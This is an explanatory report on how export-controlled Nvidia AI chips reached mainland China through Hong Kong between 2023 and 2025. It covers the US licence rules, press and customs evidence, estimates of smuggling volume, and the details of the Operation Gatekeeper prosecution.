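# Hong Kong as a transshipment route for export-controlled AI chips, 2023–2025

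## US chip controls and Hong Kong's place in them

Between 2023 and 2025, advanced AI chips designed by the American company Nvidia kept reaching mainland China, although the United States had required a licence to send them there since 2022. Some went through Hong Kong, a Chinese city that borders the mainland technology hub of Shenzhen and has its own customs service, currency and company registry. Much of Hong Kong's trade is transshipment, which means sending goods through an intermediate place on the way to their final destination. Transshipment is ordinary and legal unless it breaks a licence rule. Diversion means moving controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities.

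The episode matters to AI policy because the chip controls are the most ambitious attempt so far at compute governance, which means influencing AI development by controlling or monitoring the computing power it needs. Anyone can copy software, and researchers can move abroad, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make and which officials can count or stop at a border. Chips are harder to track once they have been sold. US officials can carry out an end-use check, visiting a buyer to confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be. Engineers have also proposed location verification, a set of technical methods for confirming where a chip is after it is sold.

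### The chips and the rules

The controlled chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw video-game images, which requires many small calculations at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, and GPUs are now the most widely used type of chip for training and running AI models. The Nvidia models at issue include the A100, its successor the H100, and the newer H200 and B200. Their computing power varies considerably, so analysts measure mixed batches in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

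Developers train large models on many GPUs, which exchange intermediate results throughout the training run. Training speed therefore depends on how fast each chip exchanges data with the others as well as how fast it calculates, and US officials have set legal limits on each of these speeds at different times.

Export controls are US rules that require a government licence to send or resell listed goods to certain countries or buyers, even from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS says it controls AI chips because they have military as well as commercial uses. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the audit agency of Congress, BIS has reported that China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct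 espionage.

The first restriction came in a private notice on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 31 August. The next day, McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that the ban also affected Nvidia's rival AMD. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022), BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter if it sees an unacceptable risk of military use or diversion, but it rarely does so. Converge Digest reported that the restriction on Nvidia also covered complete computer systems containing the two chips, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. Nvidia had expected about $400 million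 in potentially affected sales to China that quarter.

As an exception to the notice, the government let Nvidia keep handling A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Hong Kong therefore remained an authorised stop in Nvidia's supply chain for a year after the notice, and an H100 in a warehouse there in the spring of 2023 was not by itself a sign of smuggling.

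On 7 October 2022 BIS released a rule that applied to all exporters. It set technical thresholds for advanced computing chips and established a "presumption of denial" for applications to export them to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, meaning the applicant has to supply the evidence for an exception. According to GAO, the rule also covered chips made abroad with certain US technology. Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States but has them manufactured in Taiwan, so without that provision the rule would not have covered most of the chips it targeted.

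Like the letter to Nvidia, the October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both calculated and communicated with other chips at high speed. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and sold them legally. It is unclear how much the slower link hampered Chinese developers, since DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, used the H800.

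BIS closed this gap with a further rule, released on 17 October 2023. The new test used total processing performance, a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do, and performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area. A slower link no longer kept a chip outside the controls, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence. The density measure addressed another possible workaround, in which a manufacturer sells smaller chips that each stay under the limit and the customer combines more of them.

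Nvidia responded with the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but ample memory bandwidth, which makes it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement covers any chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. BIS had dropped data speed as a test for the A800 but now used it as the test for the H20. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s in that quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

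The ban was short. By August 2025 BIS had approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, and licences for the more powerful H200 came later. Whether an Nvidia chip reached China in violation of the controls therefore depends on its model and export date, and press accounts do not always give both. An H800 bought in the summer of 2023 was lawful, as was an H20 bought in 2024. Chinese companies could also have stockpiled chips, since Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 oblige Nvidia to let customers there buy a year's supply of GPUs, according to the Congressional Research Service.

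### Hong Kong in US export law

After Britain handed Hong Kong over to China in 1997, the city had easier access to American technology than the mainland did, because the United States-Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992 let the US continue to treat it separately. The US ended that arrangement in 2020, in steps set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020).

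On 27 May 2020, with Beijing preparing a national security law for the city, the Secretary of State certified to Congress that Hong Kong no longer warranted separate treatment under US law. On 30 June BIS suspended the licence exceptions that had favoured Hong Kong over the mainland. On 14 July President Trump signed Executive Order 13936, which directed agencies to end the remaining differences in treatment. BIS removed Hong Kong from its list of destinations on 23 December, and Hong Kong has had the same licence requirements as China since then. BIS said it made the change because the US government could "no longer distinguish" between exporting controlled items to Hong Kong and to China.

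Hong Kong fell under the chip controls automatically because of changes made almost two years earlier. The December 2020 rule placed the city in the group of arms-embargoed countries, to which the presumption of denial would later apply. It also extended to Hong Kong the military end-user provision that BIS would use for its letter to Nvidia.

Shipping an H100 to Hong Kong without the required licence is a violation once the chip is delivered there, whether or not it goes on to Shenzhen. A smuggler therefore gains nothing by naming Hong Kong on an American export form, because it triggers the same licence requirement as Shenzhen. It is more useful to name a third country, such as Malaysia or Singapore, where most buyers could order the same chips without a licence. BIS issued a rule in January 2025 that would have extended licensing to most of the world, but rescinded it in May. A smuggler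 can also use a plausible front to buy chips, because exporters must look into warning signs but their liability for a chip's final use depends on what they knew.

Some differences between Hong Kong and mainland China survive from before 2020. Hong Kong still runs its own customs and export control systems, and the Bureau of Industry and Security kept a few provisions that reflect this. For instance, American export filings can still list Hong Kong as the destination, even though the licence rules for China apply. Researchers can therefore count shipments to the city separately from those to the mainland.

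In July 2026 the Trump administration let the national emergency behind the 2020 order lapse, and accounts of the legal effect conflict. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that both the order and its mandate to treat exports to Hong Kong like exports to China had expired. China's Ministry of Commerce said the United States had confirmed that the order would be terminated. Nine Democratic Members of Congress (2026) wrote to the president in August that they understood the order to remain in force, and asked him which export-control provisions still applied.

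The text of the 2020 rule suggests that Hong Kong would still be treated as part of China if the emergency ended. BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not depend on a declared emergency, and the treatment stays in the regulations until BIS rewrites them. The dispute hardly matters for shipments made between 2023 and 2025, because the emergency was in force throughout.

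### Why the route was practical

If Hong Kong offered no legal advantage under US law, much of its attraction must come from geography and commerce. Trucks and private cars cross the land border all day to and from Shenzhen, where traders openly dealt in restricted chips. A server carrying eight GPUs fits in a van, though it is worth more than many houses. Hong Kong is also a free port that charges no general tariff on imports, so valuable electronics can arrive, change hands and leave again at little cost.

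Hong Kong companies are also easy to obtain. A 2024 Reuters investigation carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard examined the supply of restricted electronics to Russia, but the commercial arrangements it found are not specific to Russia. Customs data showed that more than 200 Hong Kong-registered firms shipped nearly $2 billion of goods to Russian buyers between August and December 2023. About $17.6 million of that was Nvidia products, including small modules used in drones. When reporters visited the firms' registered addresses, they found shuttered offices and, in one case, a mouldy room stacked with hundreds of letters from the Hong Kong companies registry. These are signs of a shell company, a registered company with little or no business of its own that someone uses to hide who is buying or paying.

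Asked about the Russian trade, the Hong Kong government told Reuters that it does not implement other countries' unilateral sanctions and has no legal authority to act on them, though it was "enforcing vigorously" UN Security Council sanctions. A US licence requirement for chips is a different instrument from a sanction, but the same reasoning applies, since both are foreign law that no Hong Kong statute adopts.

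Buyers in mainland China also run little risk. Mainland law does not forbid buying or selling Nvidia's restricted GPUs, so a trader in Shenzhen can advertise them and a data centre can install them without hiding it from the local police. In 2025, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 and effectively blacklisted another model made for China. Nvidia had designed both models to be exportable, and the regulators were not enforcing American rules.

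Hong Kong controls goods with both civilian and military uses under its own Import and Export Ordinance, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It also punishes people who move cargo without declaring it. On 28 July 2026, customs officers at the Shenzhen Bay crossing stopped a private car leaving for the mainland and found about 225,000 electronic chips worth about HK$6.25 million (US$790,000). According to Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026), prosecutors charged the driver and his passenger with attempting to export unmanifested cargo, which carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of HK$2 million.

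Those chips were worth about $3.50 each, so they were not AI hardware; a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars. The two men face trial for leaving the goods off a manifest, and the charge would be the same for any other undeclared cargo. An exporter who correctly declared a crate of H100s at the same crossing would not have committed this offence, even if US law prohibited the shipment.

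### Passage, company and payment

The claim that chips "went through Hong Kong" can mean different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The goods may physically pass through Hong Kong before someone takes them over the border. Shipping documents, customs records or a seizure can establish this. It is also the clearest breach of the US rules, because delivering the goods to the city without the required licence is enough to violate them.

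Hong Kong may instead be where the company of record is based, meaning the firm named as buyer, consignee or shipper on the order or shipping papers. The chips might travel from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to the mainland without passing through the city. US law can still reach such a firm. The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 applies to sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including Hong Kong, wherever it takes delivery. BIS can also put a firm on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies, people and addresses to which US-controlled goods may not be sent without a licence, and it has listed Hong Kong companies. Both measures require a named firm, and if that firm is a shell company, an investigator still has to find out who is behind it.

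In other cases, Hong Kong may be only the source of payment. A company there, or an account at a Hong Kong bank, pays for chips that a different firm has ordered for delivery to a third country. The payment is weak evidence of where the chips went, because the payer need not be the exporter. But it can help investigators find the real customer, particularly when the declared buyer is a small firm elsewhere with no visible means of affording the order.

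A single deal can involve all of these, but a Hong Kong address on an invoice does not show that the chips were ever in Hong Kong, and chips can change planes there without having a Hong Kong buyer.

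## What reporters, trade records and estimates show

### What traders told reporters

In June 2023, less than a year after the United States restricted the A100 and H100, ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China told Reuters they could easily get small numbers of A100s (Inquirer Business, *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, 2023). Two vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district asked $20,000 a chip, double the usual price. Only one of the ten could supply H100s.

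Some of the customers were in Hong Kong. Ivan Lau, co-founder of the Hong Kong start-up Pantheon Lab, was negotiating to buy two to four A100s at HK$150,000 ($19,150) each, without warranty or support. A lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong said his department had bought four from local vendors for research. Chips like these stayed in the city, so even an accurate count of restricted GPUs entering Hong Kong would overstate the number that reached the mainland.

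The vendors told Reuters they obtained surplus stock left after Nvidia's large shipments to big American firms, or imported chips through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. In their account, Hong Kong was more a market than a gateway. Reuters could not estimate how many chips were moving, and interviews with small dealers would not cover companies that arranged their own imports.

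By the following year the reported deals were much larger. In August 2024 Swanson and Fu reported in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* on a New York Times investigation based on more than 85 interviews, corporate records and visits to companies. One vendor in Shenzhen said companies came to him for 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another trader said he had recently shipped servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message to his supplier arranging an April delivery for $103 million, or about $50,000 a chip including the servers.

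This is the most specific claim in these press investigations that a large consignment physically passed through Hong Kong, but it rests on what the trader chose to show. The photographs are evidence that he had access to servers, and the message is evidence that he had agreed a deal. Neither documents a border crossing, and a broker may exaggerate his turnover. Mainland law does not forbid the trade, so he had little legal reason to invent the story or to hide it. Swanson and Fu wrote that the overall scale was unclear.

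In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that April. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to a Reuters summary by Singh (2025), *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) noted that the total was an estimate based on the contracts the newspaper's reporters had seen. Reuters could not verify the total independently.

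The most sought-after product was the B200, which distributors began selling in May to suppliers of Chinese data centres. According to Singh, the distributors were in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces, and Chinese groups obtained chips in Southeast Asia. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* also pointed to Thailand and Malaysia. Neither summary mentions Hong Kong. Guangdong borders the city, but that is not enough evidence to attribute any of the $1 billion to a Hong Kong route.

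Online advertisements mention Hong Kong more often, but they are weaker evidence than a contract because vendors can advertise stock they do not have. Reuters also heard in 2023 that dealers were passing off refurbished chips as A100s. In November 2026 WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* described dozens of Chinese vendors on the marketplace AliExpress offering H100s, H200s and newer chips, typically from warehouses in Hong Kong or elsewhere abroad. One reseller, Runli Tech, advertised 80 servers that it said were in Malaysia and would go to Hong Kong, then to Russia or another country.

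### Customs and procurement records

Shipping records contain names and dates that traders leave out. In 2025 the investigative group AEOW/INPACT used them to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, together worth $642,060. Etron Vietnam Technologies sent eight A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong in July 2024 and 16 in October. Elb is a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a Shanghai-listed electronics manufacturer, which incorporated it in Hong Kong in 2019 to buy components and expand abroad.

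The delivery address and the company of record were therefore both in Hong Kong. AEOW/INPACT concluded that Elb's parent was sending the chips back to the mainland. The ownership makes that plausible, but the published evidence traces the chips only as far as Hong Kong, and customs data do not record whether anyone held an American licence.

The other route the group traced bypassed Hong Kong. In February and March 2025, a Malaysian freight company sent two consignments by air to a buyer in Chengdu, in western China. One was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", but GeForce is Nvidia's gaming line and has no H100. AEOW/INPACT suspected deliberate disguise. It could equally have been a clerical error, and a smuggler trying to hide an H100 would be unlikely to name it on the label.

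A larger search by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth roughly $270,000, about the price of one server with eight H100s. C4ADS gives a combined total for Hong Kong and China, so the Hong Kong shipments in its sample were worth at most $13.4 million.

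C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips that the documents named explicitly. This method finds careless shippers more easily than careful ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites Chinese sellers who told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. A search for "H100" in customs data would miss such shipments.

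C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for the New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips, some of them on the US Entity List. Its later brief, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in university and research contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies involved in such purchases.

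These documents are good evidence that Chinese state bodies wanted restricted chips and often found suppliers, but poor evidence of smuggling routes. A tender may never lead to a purchase, and C4ADS's examples include one from Shanghai Maritime University that had not yet been awarded. The documents also usually omit the import date, and some of the A800s and H800s in Costello's records may have arrived lawfully before October 2023.

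### How analysts estimate the total

Known cases add up to far less than the whole trade, so analysts have tried to estimate the rest. In an influential early attempt, published by CNAS and covering 2024, Grunewald and Fist modelled two methods of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud-computing companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and send on part of the order. They ran the model many times, varying inputs such as the number of fronts and the size of orders within plausible limits. Their median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

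As a rough check, CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings that stated quantities implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and a broker with access to someone else's inventory could easily list it as his own.

The most detailed estimate so far comes from *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The group's analysts reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so they estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once from each end.

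For the export end, they compiled allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. These came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, supply almost nine-tenths of the computing power. Most of the allegations remain unproven, so the analysts discounted them. They allowed for anywhere between none and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips having gone to China, for example, and assumed that reporting in general was about 80% accurate. Then they scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had detected:

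total smuggled = (alleged quantity × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling detected

The detection rate is mostly a judgement. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argued that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than many illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, although a note gives 60% as the upper end.

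This calculation produced a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of 25%, that corresponds to roughly 130,000 that were both detected and delivered. Keeping that number fixed and changing only the detection rate shows how much depends on it:

| Assumed share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 265,000 |
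| 80% | 165,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation varied all the inputs together, so its results do not match these rows exactly. But the eightfold spread comes from the denominator, so examining the individual cases more carefully cannot narrow it.

To estimate sales within China, the analysts multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year. Newspaper investigations in 2024 had counted between 70 and 100 sellers. The model used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. For annual sales per vendor, it used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips. The ceiling was higher for the period of the H20 ban because the Financial Times had found one company selling about $400 million worth of chips during it. The analysts assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such middlemen and scaled up the total to include the rest.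 This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the export side because firmer cases supported it. The combined median was 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the resale figure than the weighting alone would make it, because both sets contain a few very large values that raise the median when the results are averaged.

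The two halves agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Five cases appear in both tables, and some of the chips counted in the Financial Times's $1 billion figure may be the same ones prosecutors later described in the Super Micro indictment. Epoch AI also took its resale method and its usual range for sales per vendor from CNAS, so it is unsurprising that their estimates for 2024 are close, at 169,000 chips for Epoch AI and about 136,000 for CNAS. The gap is wider in computing power, at 159,000 H100-equivalents for Epoch AI and 103,000 for CNAS, because Epoch AI assumed fewer of the chips were old A100s. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS work through 2025 and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents, but his estimate also rests on the original assumptions.

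Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* later reported a higher figure, citing analysts' claims that banned chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had reached China. That would be near the top of Epoch AI's range if the chips were H100s, and above it if many were newer models.

### Hong Kong's share

Neither Epoch AI nor CNAS breaks its total down by route. In both methods in the CNAS model, chips pass through unspecified third countries, and either method could involve a Hong Kong buyer, a Hong Kong warehouse or neither.

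The closest thing to an estimate for a single route is for Malaysia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap, because an exporter has reason to misdeclare the destination, while the importer is breaking no Chinese law and can declare the servers openly.

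Trade through Hong Kong could also produce the gap between China's recorded imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports to China. Customs services generally attribute imports to the country of origin, but an exporter may list the first stop as the destination. A server declared for Hong Kong when it left Malaysia and then taken to Shenzhen could appear in China's figures as Malaysian and be missing from Malaysia's exports to China. Some of the $3 billion recorded as Malaysian may therefore have passed through Hong Kong, but the totals alone don't show how much.

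Hong Kong's own statistics are too coarse to show how many export-controlled AI chips pass through the city. It re-exported $124 billion of chips to the mainland in the first five months of 2026, 52% of China's chip imports, according to The Next Web's *Hong Kong now handles more than half of China's chip imports* (2026). The data do not identify chip models, and about 40% of the chips Hong Kong handles come from mainland China. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling over two years would be worth about $12 billion at the prices in the Super Micro case, or roughly two weeks of these re-exports. Not all of the smuggled hardware would be recorded as chips, because customs officers classify a GPU inside a finished server as part of a computer.

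Hong Kong's imports from Taiwan and South Korea rose sharply in 2024. The Taiwanese researcher Shih Chien-yu told Radio Free Asia (*Hong Kong sees spike in imports from Taiwan, South Korea*) that AI servers could be one cause, because a few expensive machines quickly raise the value of trade. He added that the servers could easily be re-exported to the mainland. This is a reasonable guess, but the import figures do not confirm it.

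Counting chips in warehouses has also become less informative. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The stockpile built up after Washington began permitting sales to approved Chinese customers. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile has nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had moved by indirect routes, but gave no number.

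Reporting and trade records for 2023 to 2025 document a little over 2,000 specific chips in Hong Kong or on their way there. Nearly all of them belong to the one trader who spoke to the New York Times. The total is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. Hong Kong's actual share is unknown because most of the chips in that estimate have no documented route.

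### Whether the volume matters

Nvidia has long played down the trade. In July 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia supports only authorised products. When B300 chips later turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, the company acknowledged smuggling but called it "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

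Lack of support does carry some risk, because large clusters suffer regular hardware failures and an owner who cannot get repairs or replacement parts will lose capacity. Chinese buyers have accepted that risk even at very high prices. By the end of October 2026, AsiaOne reported, mainland sellers wanted more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for one with newer Blackwell chips. Middlemen have also offered ready-built racks, so buyers need not assemble the hardware themselves. The prices suggest that the controls, together with Beijing's own import limits, still make computing power scarce and expensive in China.

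Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like the Hao Global smuggling ring, which sought about 7,000 chips, are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or even a million GPUs that developers need for the most advanced models. He thought quantities like Hao Global's might still go to research institutions or to military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters.

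Epoch AI's much larger total does not refute him, because several hundred thousand chips scattered among hundreds of buyers cannot work together on one training run. They can still run finished models for customers and support many smaller experiments. His objection would fail if one of the biggest alleged diversions had mostly supplied a single developer, but the estimates do not identify who received the chips. The Wire China also cited a Reuters report in which an unnamed senior US official said DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. If true, that would be a serious counterexample to Nvidia's argument, but the claim rests on that one official.

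The volume looks large compared with China's own resources. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate would make them about a third of all the AI computing power in China by the end of 2025, but only 3% of the world's. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, November 2026) put the Chinese share at "almost half", but that figure also includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, which US rules generally allowed in 2025.

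Military use depends much less on the national total. Nvidia told The Wire China that China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces, but Costello found Chinese military units and defence universities still seeking Nvidia GPUs by name years after the controls began. A shipment the size of those AEOW/INPACT traced to Hong Kong can supply a laboratory that needs one server for simulations.

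## What the smuggling prosecutions show

US prosecutors can obtain bank records, private messages and sometimes the goods themselves, so their cases provide more detail about individual deals than customs data or interviews with traders. The best-documented case involving a Hong Kong company is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that federal prosecutors in Houston made public on 8 December 2025.

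Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global were at the centre of the smuggling network. Both pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. The allegations against them come mainly from sworn statements by two BIS agents, who had to show only probable cause, a far lower standard than a jury applies.

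### Hao Global's two orders

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it dormant until October 2024, when he began ordering Nvidia baseboards from the North Carolina operation of the computer maker Lenovo. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs and forms the core of an AI server. His first order was for 60 H100 baseboards, for a total of $10.8 million. With eight GPUs on each, that is 480 chips at $22,500 apiece. According to The Wire China, he told Lenovo's compliance staff that the baseboards were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen that the court documents do not name.

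Hsu flew to North Carolina on 12 November to inspect the boards, then described them on the shipping papers as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. A courier took them to New York, flew them to Singapore on 25 November and sent them on to Hong Kong. This is stronger evidence that chips physically passed through the city than the photographs and messages a trader showed the New York Times, because it comes from court documents in a case where the exporter pleaded guilty. The published route ends in Hong Kong, but the boards probably went on to Shenzhen, given the buyer's address.

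The customer for the second order was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics firm, which wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he said the end user was an AI company in Thailand. He and Lenovo split the order into three parts, and Hsu tried to export the first 32 baseboards through Atlanta, where BIS agents stopped them on 24 February.

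The Wire China found no sign in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo said it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork.

### Who was behind Fortune Global

Fortune Global is a Hong Kong company incorporated in 2020, and on paper its sole owner is a person named Wang Lei. The Wire China concluded that its real controller was Shengda Global Service Technology, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. The website went offline after the reporters contacted Shengda.

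The BIS agents' statements support the connection, although they identify the companies only as a "Hong Kong Logistics Company" and a "Shenzhen Technology Company". In *Criminal Complaint*, the statement supporting the charge against Yuan, Fox (2025) wrote that an employee of the Shenzhen firm acted for the Hong Kong one. In the matching *Criminal Complaint* against Gong, O'Neill (2025) left the Chinese title of a group chat partly untranslated. The title begins with *fuyun*, which means "good fortune" and fits the name Fortune Global.

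This is good evidence that Shengda's people ran at least some of Fortune Global's business, and that an investigator who checked only the Hong Kong company register would have found the wrong person, but it does not prove ownership. Fortune Global also did real business. Fox reports that an executive at a Beijing data-centre company called the Hong Kong firm a "best friend" that had helped his company a great deal. The Wire China identified the executive's company as Asiacom, whose clients include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nothing in the published case connects any of those clients to these chips.

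Hao Global received more than $50 million for the scheme in transfers that originated in China, much of it through companies in other Asian countries. Fortune Global sent $1.5 million from Hong Kong, about 3% of that total. This money was useful to investigators because it came directly from the customer, while other Chinese buyers paid through front companies.

### The relabelling operation

After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu began sending chips through warehouses in the New York area. Gong, a former IBM engineer with an IT business in Brooklyn, allegedly hired workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with ones for "Sandkyan", a brand that does not seem to exist. O'Neill wrote that Gong organised the workers in a group chat called "stick labels in warehouses". One worker told agents he suspected the job "was not a good thing", because he had seen videos on Chinese social media about the export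 restrictions.

Between March and May 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations for "adapters" bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, stating that the goods needed no licence. Its employees told agents that someone in Hong Kong directed the shipments. The declared exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

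One set of papers from mid-March listed Fortune Global as the final recipient of three pallets holding 23 pieces labelled "Sandkyan Adapter Group". The agents believe these were Nvidia GPUs that went to Hong Kong through Canada. If they are right, Hong Kong was both the buyer's home and a place the goods passed through. But the agents never saw inside the boxes and inferred the contents from the false description, which matched that of other shipments.

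On 10 May agents learned of the next batch, pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later an undercover agent watched workers there changing the labels, and one told him in Mandarin that it was for "export purposes". BIS removed the goods the next day. They included 91 H200 baseboards and more than 30 servers, and agents valued everything at about $30.3 million. Two shipping documents in the warehouse listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, so at least some of the hardware had not come from Hsu.

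The intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. On 20 May a man associated with Fortune Global offered him $1 million to return them if inspectors could check them first. Yuan, who ran Asiacom's American subsidiary in Virginia, allegedly supplied six inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The inspectors counted the goods on 27 May while agents watched, and an associate wired the $1 million to a bank account that the US government had set up in Houston. BIS agents detained the cargo when three trucks came for it the next morning. One participant told the others in a group chat to dissolve it and delete everyone.

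According to Fox, an Asiacom executive circulated a document in June about how to explain the purchase to BIS. It described a second Colorado company, the supposed owner of the chips, as a shell that could not survive close scrutiny, and suggested building a simple website for it. Yuan warned that the changes would be "quite obvious".

A smaller batch of 85 A100s also shows that a declared destination can be unreliable. On 3 June agents found the chips in a New Jersey warehouse with papers for a buyer in Germany. Three days later the papers listed Taiwan as the destination. BIS detained the shipment, worth about $663,000, before it left the country. Meanwhile, a parcel containing hundreds of Sandkyan labels had arrived from Hong Kong at the Virginia office where the A100s had been stored.

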